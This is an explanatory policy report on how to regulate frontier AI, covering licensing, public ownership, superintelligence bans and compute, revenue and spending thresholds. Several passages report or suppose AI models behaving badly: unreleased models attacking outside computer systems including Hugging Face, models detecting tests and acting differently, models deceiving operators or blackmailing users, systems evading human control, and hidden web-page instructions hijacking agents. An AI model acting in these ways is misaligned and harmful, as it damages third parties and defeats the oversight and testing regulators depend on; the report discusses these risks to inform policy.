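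The draft's timing is also a serious problem, because the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, so the wait could span several generations of models. Still, an agency that began testing before it had hired anyone would face the same overload that Khan warns about in OpenAI's plan. Congress could fund the hiring now, before it settles the rest of the bill.

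### Approval without a law

The United States already has something close to a licensing system, with few of the protections in these bills. Conner called the White House's secret framework "de facto" licensing, and had traced its development in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks after the export-control directive against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" for users who had expected full access. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

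OpenAI agreed to the request, so the process was formally voluntary, but Conner argues that the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic and knew that refusing could hurt it. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been justified, but objects that while the rules stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats every company alike. The government could favor a developer with ties to the president, or give one political party early access to a powerful model. Conner wants Congress to authorize temporary restrictions with compulsory disclosure and court review, and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule them.

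These events weaken the argument that a licensing law would introduce government control where none exists. Officials already influence releases, so the choice is partly between public rules and private pressure. But a law would make the control permanent and harder for companies to resist. The executive branch also keeps adding its own requirements. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

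### Drugs, reactors and airplanes

Supporters of approval often compare AI models to medicines, and the history of American drug law is directly relevant to OpenAI's deadline rule. Under a 1938 law, a new drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval, so reviewers no longer had to keep returning an application to stop an unsafe drug from being sold.

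Drug regulation also begins well before sale. A company generally has to give the FDA 30 days to object before first testing a new drug on people. The draft SAFE AI Act follows similar logic, because an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

A drug trial is a better guide to a drug's effects than a safety test is to a model's, because a model may detect that it is being tested and act more carefully. A model is also used far more often than a drug. If evaluators run 10,000 tests of a model without seeing a dangerous failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, a rate just under that limit would still allow almost 30,000 failures a day. The model can also gain new abilities when a user connects it to other software, which is one reason a single approval could not settle its safety permanently.

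A regulator would approve some dangerous models and block some safe ones. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch 90 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones. On average, it would block 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones. If each dangerous model would have carried a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, blocking 1.8 of them saves an expected $18 billion. If delaying a safe model costs society $1 billion, the delays cost $9.8 billion in total and the regulator does more good than harm. At $2 billion each, they cost $19.6 billion and it does more harm than good. The case for approval therefore depends heavily on how accurate the tests are and how quickly the regulator can correct a mistake.

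Nuclear power is closer to AI in one respect, since a reactor accident can harm people who never chose to use the product. American regulators have traditionally required one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. The equivalent for AI would be one permit for a large training run and another for deployment. A training permit could prevent a dangerous model from being built, but the regulator would have to judge the model before anyone could test it.

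Reactor licensing is also slow. The company building two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a license in 2008 and received it in 2012. Four years would be far too long to review an AI model, but it is only about a tenth of the 40 years that a reactor's first license lasts. For a model that is useful for a year, a tenth is roughly five weeks, close to the 30 days that the White House now asks of developers. This suggests that AI licensing need not take as long as nuclear licensing. Estimating risk is a harder problem. Engineers can calculate a reactor's accident risk from estimates of how often parts such as pumps and valves fail, but developers have no comparable way to calculate how often a model will try to evade control.

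Khan describes Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's. The government could block the deployment of a model that failed testing or reverse a deployment that had already happened. The power to reverse a deployment matters because tests will miss some problems, and it works for a model that runs on its developer's computers. Officials cannot recall an open-weight model the way they can ground a type of airplane, so a check before release is much more important for those models.

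### A public project or public ownership

Government could also take part in building the models. Nuclear technology began this way in the United States. A 1946 law gave the government a monopoly over the production of nuclear fuel for reactors and bombs, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The commission mainly wanted the United States to develop it before China did, so its plan would have used public money to speed up the work.

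A project with allies could have a different purpose. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought draw on the example of Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members bought shares and earned returns on them. Comsat, the American member, was a private company created by Congress and initially held about 61 percent.

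An AI project like this could carry out the largest training runs for all its members. The United States would lead, allied governments and private companies would invest, and members would agree to ban rival runs of the same size on their territory. Companies could compete for contracts to train the models and could build their own products on them. Governments would then help decide whether to train a model, instead of learning about it from the developer afterward.

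The best argument for such a project is that it would end the race among its members. If six developers each do a training run with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 6 percent. One shared run with the same safeguards would carry a 1 percent chance, and the members could delay it without losing customers to one another. The project would also have only one set of model weights to protect from theft.

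However, a single project would make any one design mistake matter more and leave outsiders with no competing model for comparison. China would remain outside and might speed up its own work in response. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, concluded that Western efforts should not merge, mainly because a merger would concentrate power.

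Full nationalization would put AI developers under government ownership. Its supporters can point out that a government, unlike a private company, is supposed to care about damage to all its citizens. A public owner could also cancel a profitable release without answering to shareholders. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have had the Energy Department include nationalization among the options for managing superintelligence.

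Public ownership has not always made developers careful. The US government owned its nuclear weapons program and still exposed people downwind of its Nevada tests to radioactive fallout. Congress set up a fund to compensate them in 1990. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split those jobs in 1974. A national AI developer would need an outside regulator as much as a private one does. The regulator might find it harder to stand up to another part of government, especially if the military wanted the model.

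Nationalization would also be hard to carry out. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and compensating the owners of a frontier developer would be expensive. The government would then own the computers and model weights, but the researchers could leave. A joint project would avoid some of these problems because companies and their staff would join by contract. Congress could also start with one training run before deciding whether to give the project a monopoly.

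### Banning superintelligence

A ban would go further by prohibiting both companies and governments from building certain systems. On September 23, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

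Supporters of a ban argue that a regulator can license a product only if it has a test that separates safe versions from dangerous ones. A system much more capable than its examiners may be able to pass their tests while hiding what it would do after release. A licensing agency would then have to either refuse every application or approve something it did not understand. Supporters want Congress to refuse in advance, before a company has spent billions of dollars on a model and started to lobby for its release.

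A ban need not be permanent. A 2025 statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. These conditions would let the law respond to better safety research, but the statement leaves open how to determine whether scientists agree.

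Either kind of ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, because a company that built it might not be able to control it. The law therefore has to identify earlier systems that could lead to superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use.

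Better wording can only partly resolve this objection, because the abilities that seem most likely to lead to superintelligence usually come in degrees. Today's models already help their developers write code and run experiments, so a ban on models that contribute to AI research would cover much of the industry. A ban on models that can replace every human researcher would leave current products alone, but it might take effect too late. Congress could set a measurable limit between these points, or let the new department decide case by case. Case-by-case decisions would bring back much of the discretion, and many of the testing problems, of a licensing system.

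A national ban would not bind developers abroad. If the United States stopped and China continued, the ban might mainly change who built superintelligence first. Barrett reported that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act when Sanders presented his bill. An international agreement would address much of the concern about foreign developers if governments could verify that others were obeying it. Without one, supporters of a ban would have to argue that stopping American development would make other countries more likely to stop, or that avoiding a disaster at home is worth the risk of falling behind.

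Reason reported that Casar has since described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave most existing uses of AI alone and target the process that could make AI's abilities grow faster than people can assess them. The SAFE AI Act draft could have a similar effect through CAISI's power to require human oversight. A statutory ban would be harder for a future administration to weaken, but CAISI could adjust its rules as researchers learned which kinds of automated research were dangerous.

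## Whether rules should cover uses, models or companies

Lawmakers have to decide what the rules cover, whoever enforces them. They can regulate particular uses of AI (such as hiring or lending), particular models, or the companies that build the models. One popular position is that rules should apply to the training runs that produce frontier models and exempt the tools that help individuals and small developers.

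### OpenAI's capability threshold

OpenAI was an early source of this position. *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders, proposed an international authority that could inspect and audit any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects could build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. The founders thought AI systems at the time carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and they worried that regulating weaker models in the same way would distract from superintelligence.

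Altman had told a Senate hearing much the same thing six days earlier. Gorrell's *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing* reports that he wanted licenses for larger companies such as Google and OpenAI but ideally not for smaller open-source developers. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he preferred a threshold based on capability to one based on computing power. But when Sen. Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities concerned him, Altman was reluctant to answer. In his June *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked for licensing or registration above "a crucial threshold of capabilities," again without defining it.

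OpenAI has tended to propose thresholds just above the capabilities of the models it was selling. In November 2025, its *AI progress and recommendations* argued that almost all uses of "today's technology" should face minimal new regulation. By then the company's models were far more capable than those it had wanted to exempt in 2023. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal law then put the threshold below its own best models. OpenAI acknowledged that AI systems were beginning to show worrying abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, but still wanted to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups and researchers. A sequel about the Hugging Face hack, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks governments to place some duties on almost everyone, requiring companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and even users to secure the systems they control.

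Support for special rules for frontier AI now extends well beyond OpenAI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI by mid-July 2026. But lawmakers could spare small developers without regulating training runs. They could punish only harmful uses of AI or cover only companies that spend a great deal on it, and each kind of rule would address different dangers.

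### Regulating uses

Matt Perault of the startup investor Andreessen Horowitz argues that governments have usually regulated technology by how people use it. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not tell manufacturers how to make hammers. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) adds the example of the internet. Lawmakers did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, but they still held websites and users responsible for breaking the law. Arthur Mensch, who leads the French AI developer Mistral, used a similar comparison to argue against the EU's rules for models. He pointed out that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C programming language, which people can use to write it (quoted in Willison 2023).

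The main attraction of regulating uses is that it deals with harm directly. a16z calls regulating development "a bank shot." To reduce fraud, the firm would rather the government prosecute people who commit it than ask developers of useful tools to predict whether fraudsters might want them. Perault thinks existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already cover most harm from AI, though prosecutors may need technical training to enforce them.

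Researchers would also be free to train any model they liked. That matters most to small companies, because compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's size. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 10 percent of annual spending for a startup that spends $20 million, but 0.01 percent for a company that spends $20 billion.

Businesses that use a model may also understand some of its risks better than the developer does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a developer that can document known biases in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly notes that no regulator can test how a model will behave with a tool that does not exist yet.

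These arguments are weaker for catastrophes. The threat of prison may not deter someone planning a mass killing. The hammer is also a selective example, because governments do regulate how companies make cars, medicines and aircraft. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* concedes some of this by suggesting that a federal office test models for skill with weapons and for the ability to evade human control. But it would require developers to publicly disclose only basic facts, such as who built a model, when it came out and which languages it supports, and none of these would reveal whether the model was dangerous.

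Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, tries to adapt the approach to dangerous misuse. He or she argues that the risk comes from access to particular abilities, so policy should focus on who gets access. A provider might look for unusual patterns of use and check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive features, roughly as banks check their customers. A virologist at a known laboratory could then get help that an anonymous user could not. This is more precise than regulating every large model. But the provider would have to do the checking, and the provider is often the developer, so a rule about misuse would often still place duties on the company that built the model.

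### A job advertisement in Texas

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about the merits of liability, but they agree in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen other states have proposed the same basic framework.

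HB 1709 covered AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans, insurance, education and other important services. Developers, distributors and business users of these systems would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these requirements could be sensible for an insurer that uses AI to decide health claims.

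The difficulty came from the bill's definition of a decision, which included any smaller choice that materially affected the final one. If a small firm advertised a job on social media, the platform's algorithm would determine who saw the advertisement, and people who never saw it would be unlikely to apply. Because the firm had used an algorithm that affected people's access to a job, it would plausibly have had to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan for its use of social media. The same might have been true if it had asked a chatbot to help draft the job description. A judge might have rejected this interpretation as absurd, but the firm could not have counted on that.

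The example is flawed because, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's own account, the bill exempted business users that the federal Small Business Administration classifies as small, which in some industries includes firms with hundreds of employees. The burden would have fallen mostly on midsize and large employers, but it would still have been considerable. If 5,000 of them each used four AI tools in hiring, they would have had to assess 20,000 uses, often of the same few platforms and chatbots, without being able to see how most of those systems worked. A law on frontier developers, by contrast, would cover perhaps five to ten American companies.

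Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that rules on uses would discourage experimentation. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through the economy. If each new use carries legal risk, senior managers will want to approve it, and employees will try fewer ideas.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made this argument more broadly, saying that regulating uses requires the government to check what everyone does with AI, whereas a developer can comply with rules about the technology itself and leave its users free. Ball called this "a serious misunderstanding" in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball's later paper with Ramakrishnan comes much closer to Mowshowitz's view.

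However, HB 1709 is only one version of use-based regulation. A narrower bill could cover only tools that reject applicants or set loan terms without human review. Perault's version would not require assessments, because it would punish only employers that discriminated.

### Regulating models

Some dangers arise before a model has users. In the summer of 2026, models under development attacked outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's and government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the companies had not released these models. They also cite a report that developers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. A use-based law could treat the developer as the user and punish it afterward, but it would not specify how to run the experiment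 safely.

Training can also create problems that users cannot see. If a model learns to deceive the people who run it, a business that licenses the model may have no way to find out. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the user might even be the victim, and it makes little sense to rely on customers to stop a model from blackmailing them. A developer is in a better position to act, because if 50,000 businesses build products on the same model, the developer can fix a flaw once for all of them.

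Regulating frontier models also requires little bureaucracy, since there are so few. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they do so once or twice a year. These runs use large amounts of scarce chips and electricity, which officials can track. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the size of a run has roughly predicted the abilities of the resulting model, so governments could prepare for a model before it existed. Size has become a less reliable predictor as developers have found other ways to improve their models.

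The law would also have to define a model. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, sometimes with just the equivalent of a bug fix. They can also combine an existing model with other software or train it further. If every change created a new model, developers would constantly file reports about trivial updates, but if only major changes counted, a developer might call a big improvement an update to avoid reporting it.

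Lawmakers could avoid some of this by regulating any model with a proven dangerous ability. But developers run most of the tests that would reveal such abilities, and this rule would give them a reason not to test for them.

### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A high enough threshold would exempt startups, and officials could track companies' budgets more easily than changes in how models work.

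A covered company would answer for all its risky activities, including work on models it never releases. It might have to report regularly on any major new abilities it had found and the precautions it had taken. It would also report major decisions likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous. Because these duties would apply to the company rather than to each model, nobody would need to decide whether a model was new.

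Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise a whole bank because bad management can make its products risky overnight, whereas they can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI services are more like banking in this respect, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and can hide instructions on web pages that an AI agent might read. The developer therefore has to keep defending the model long after any pre-release test.

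The proposal mainly settles which companies the law would cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it is compatible with anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, and that they may disagree with each other about how strict to be. Their careers and views have since diverged. OpenAI hired Ball in June 2026 to lead a new policy team, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. That month, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, called for government or neutral experts to have the power to investigate frontier developers and reduce the risks, and described such regulation as "urgently required."

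### Stolen secrets and groups of small models

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the theft of an algorithmic secret as one example of a risk that model-based rules could miss. If a developer discovered a way to train models at a tenth of the usual cost and a foreign government stole the method, that government could build powerful models even if the developer had handled all its own models safely. Lawmakers cannot list methods that nobody has discovered, and a detailed list of methods to protect might help spies. A rule for companies could require the developer to identify its most sensitive research, restrict access to it and vet its employees. The same rule could reduce the risk that an insider sabotages the systems meant to keep the company's models under control.

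This is a good reason to regulate more than models, but it does not show that spending should decide which companies are covered. A law could regulate the whole of any company that has trained a very large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could be a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53 already does something similar, since it covers developers of very large models and regulates parts of how they run their companies.

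Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of small models challenges model-based triggers more directly. A developer could split a difficult task among dozens of small models working in parallel, none of them large enough for a model-based law to cover. They think it would be unwise to assume that this system is safer than one large model. It is plausible that the system is equally dangerous, but they offer no evidence that it is. A law like SB 53 could still cover the developer if it had also trained one very large model. Only a company that spent heavily and built nothing but small models would fall outside such a law, and a trigger based on spending would cover it.

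Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Suppose a developer keeps sensitive biological data out of its most capable agent but has a weaker model trained on that data. Each might pass a safety test separately, but the agent could query the weaker model. A regulator would need to know which of the developer's systems can communicate with each other.

The Hugging Face hack is stronger evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument than these hypothetical cases, although it happened a year after they wrote. OpenAI says it had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The company's choices about safeguards and isolation contributed to the harm as much as the models' abilities did. A test of the finished product with its normal safeguards on would not have revealed those choices.

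### Evasion and cheaper models

A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing itself up. If the limit were $1 billion, a developer that spent $1.8 billion could create three subsidiaries that spent $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Banking regulators check whether the same people control several companies, and labor law can treat connected firms as a single employer. Evasion would also be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

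That reply works well for subsidiaries if the statute adds their spending together, which the sample text does not yet do. It works less well for independent companies that share research or divide a project by contract, because no single owner controls them all.

The harder objection is that small developers may eventually build dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest companies would then be inadequate, but they think it would still be necessary because new dangers would keep appearing at the frontier. If only a few smaller companies could build a certain kind of dangerous model, a second set of company-based rules might cover them. If many could, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.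 They would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit they do not have "any very good answer."

In his earlier paper on private governance, Ball estimated that a given AI ability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $100 million in a year and $1 million in three. Within a few years, a company spending far below the limit could build a model that would have been at the frontier when Congress passed the law.

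Ball replies in that paper that frontier developers give society a preview of what many others will soon be able to do. Suppose officials discover that a $1 billion model can help design a pathogen. They might have two years to strengthen public health defenses before a $10 million company could build an equivalent. This warning is valuable, but the delay disappears if the frontier developer releases the model's weights or someone steals them. Exempting small developers therefore makes the most sense while dangerous abilities remain expensive.

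### Google's two tracks

Google's June 2026 paper combines the approaches. Companies that build frontier models would join its proposed industry body, while everyday applications such as chatbots would mostly fall under existing law, amended where necessary. Google argues that anything illegal without AI should also be illegal with it, and that the law should focus on what AI systems produce instead of how developers build them.

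Google does propose new rules for everyday AI. It would require companies to build chatbots that regularly remind children they are not talking to a person, and that pause and show crisis resources when asked about self-harm. It would ban game-like rewards that encourage children to use chatbots in unhealthy ways, and require hidden markers in AI-generated media. On employment, it wants better data before the government decides whether to strengthen unemployment insurance.

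The focus on outputs is also convenient for Google. In copyright, it means asking whether a particular image or text copies an existing work. Google regards training on public web pages as fair use, so writers and artists would not be owed payment just because a developer had trained a model on their work.

Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism and media at the University of Alabama, thinks the division itself is the most important part of the plan. He argues in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026) that the division treats some dangers as exceptional enough to need a new institution and makes others look familiar. Existing law usually depends on identifying a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, but AI can cause harm gradually through many small decisions. For example, search engines and chatbots might summarize a local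 newspaper's reporting and take away its readers and advertising income without clearly copying any one article. Managers might use automated tools to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals, and slowly gain power over workers who have no single decision to challenge.

To see how discrimination could escape notice in this way, suppose a social network's algorithm shows a job advertisement to qualified women 90 percent as often as to qualified men. Among those who see it, a job site then recommends women 90 percent as often as men, and among those who apply, the employer's software selects women 90 percent as often. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of discrimination, and each company's ratio is above that. But the combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The employer sees only the people who applied, so its records would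 not reveal the problem.

Gondwe's criticism does not show that the two tracks should merge. Experts in biological weapons have no special knowledge of hiring or newspapers, and a body that tried to cover everything might do all of it badly. Some gradual losses also result from ordinary competition, and lawmakers would have to decide which ones are unfair. Gondwe wants regulators of everyday AI to ask who can appeal an automated decision, who controls the data and whether creators can bargain collectively. Google's plan calls for "meaningful human oversight" of critical employment decisions but offers little on appeals or collective bargaining.

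### What a frontier-only regime leaves out

An AI system can harm children or discriminate without using a frontier model. A company can build a companion chatbot for teenagers on a cheap older model, and a program that screens job applicants may use a tiny fraction of a frontier system's computing power.

Testing a model in isolation also reveals little about such systems. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), predictive models have failed because developers trained them for tasks slightly different from their intended use. A hospital might look for its sickest patients with a program that predicts which patients will cost the most. The program could predict costs accurately and still overlook sick people who cost little because they rarely see a doctor. A regulator would find the problem only by looking at how the hospital used the program.

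Supporters of frontier rules mostly acknowledge these gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude specialized systems such as facial recognition from their proposal and accept that harmful uses may need new laws. Ball's private governance scheme leaves out algorithmic bias unless policymakers add it, which would also protect developers from civil rights claims. OpenAI would leave protecting young people to the states. a16z would bar children under 13 from AI services without a parent's consent and require parental controls for known users aged 13 to 17.

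Leaving these harms to other laws is reasonable if the other laws exist. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, recommends frontier rules to complement rules on particular uses. But Congress might pass a law for frontier developers that also blocks state protections for children, as Bullock fears the draft Great American AI Act would.

Lawmakers could also choose a different trigger for each kind of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests using test results to identify models that could help attackers, and the number of commercial users to identify models that many people depend on. The number of users also matters for child safety, since a mediocre chatbot with 20 million teenage users can do more harm to children than a highly capable model that only a few laboratories can use.

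Even then, the developer may not be the right company to regulate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that harm from online content often depends on the service that ranks, recommends and moderates it. A developer can train a model to respond carefully to questions about suicide, but the company that runs the app is more likely to know that a user is 13 and has been talking to the chatbot for six hours.

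## How thresholds decide who is covered

A law for frontier developers needs a trigger, which is the fact about a model, company or use that makes a rule apply. Legislators usually put the trigger in the definitions at the start of a statute, and the later duties apply only to those who meet them. Developers need to know whether they are covered, preferably before they pay for a training run.

California's SB 53 applies a compute threshold first, then a revenue threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

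The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold of 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and must explain how they estimated the number of operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce the threshold since August 2.

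### Estimating the size of a training run

A simple formula gives the approximate number of training operations:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

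Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, operations. The research group Epoch AI lists the same figure. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but 38 percent of California's.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward N. Kimi's model card for K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. K3 would reach the EU's threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Llama used, but would need 160 trillion to reach California's. A regulator that counted every parameter would overstate K3's training compute by a factor of 27.

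Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) also describe how to estimate training compute from the hardware used. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed for 60 days, they perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. A developer can do either calculation before training begins.

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute was used to train a model. When developers don't publish enough details, Epoch AI estimates the figure from the model's test scores. In a check against models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own records to enforce a compute threshold when a model is close to it.

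### Compute, cost, revenue and research spending

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered a version of such a model that someone had fine-tuned, or trained further, at a cost of more than $10 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that legislators added the $100 million test because, as computing became cheaper, the bill would otherwise have covered more and more ordinary models.

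In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes a chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At $2 an hour and 30 percent of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $185 million. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost about $93 million and the bill would no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as capable.

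Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size, not on whether people used them in risky settings. He also thought it could create a false sense of security about smaller models. SB 53, the scaled-down bill he signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

Revenue is easier to check than compute or cost because companies already calculate it for their accounts. The Great American AI Act draft also uses a $500 million threshold, according to Mollenkamp in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. But revenue measures how easily a company can afford compliance, and is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are.

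Research spending is closer to the activity that worries lawmakers than the compute used in a final training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year, which would count experiments that never become part of a final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though its flagship model's final run got smaller. However, a spending test requires a definition of AI research, and companies have some freedom in how they label their costs.

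The table compares the tests using three invented developers and the price of $185 million per 10^26 operations. An established lab has done a training run of 10^27 operations. A well-funded new lab has done one of 2 × 10^26 but has no revenue. A small firm has fine-tuned an open model, adding 1 percent to the 5 × 10^25 operations used to train it.

| Trigger | Established lab | New lab with no revenue | Small fine-tuning firm |
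|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations (EU) | Covered: 10^27 | Covered: 2 × 10^26 | Escapes: adds 5 × 10^23 |
| More than 10^26 operations (SB 53, lighter duties) | Covered | Covered | Escapes |
| More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million (SB 1047) | Covered: $1.9 billion | Covered: $370 million | Escapes: $1 million |
| More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue (SB 53, full duties) | Covered: $20 billion | Escapes: $0 | Escapes: $10 million |
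| More than $1 billion in annual AI research spending | Covered: $10 billion | Covered: $1.5 billion | Escapes: $5 million |

The new lab escapes only the revenue test, but in California that test determines who must publish and follow a safety framework. Investors sometimes give AI startups billions of dollars before they have anything to sell, so this gap matters in practice. Even after sales begin, a company that first earned more than $500 million in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. Lawmakers could close the gap by covering any frontier developer that met either the revenue test or the spending test.

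The small firm meets none of the tests, which is mostly what lawmakers intend. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The small firm would have to do over 30 times as much fine-tuning to reach that threshold. Few firms will, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

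### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI did a million times more pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token. At the time, a bigger pretraining run was the main way to get a better model, but developers have since found several others.

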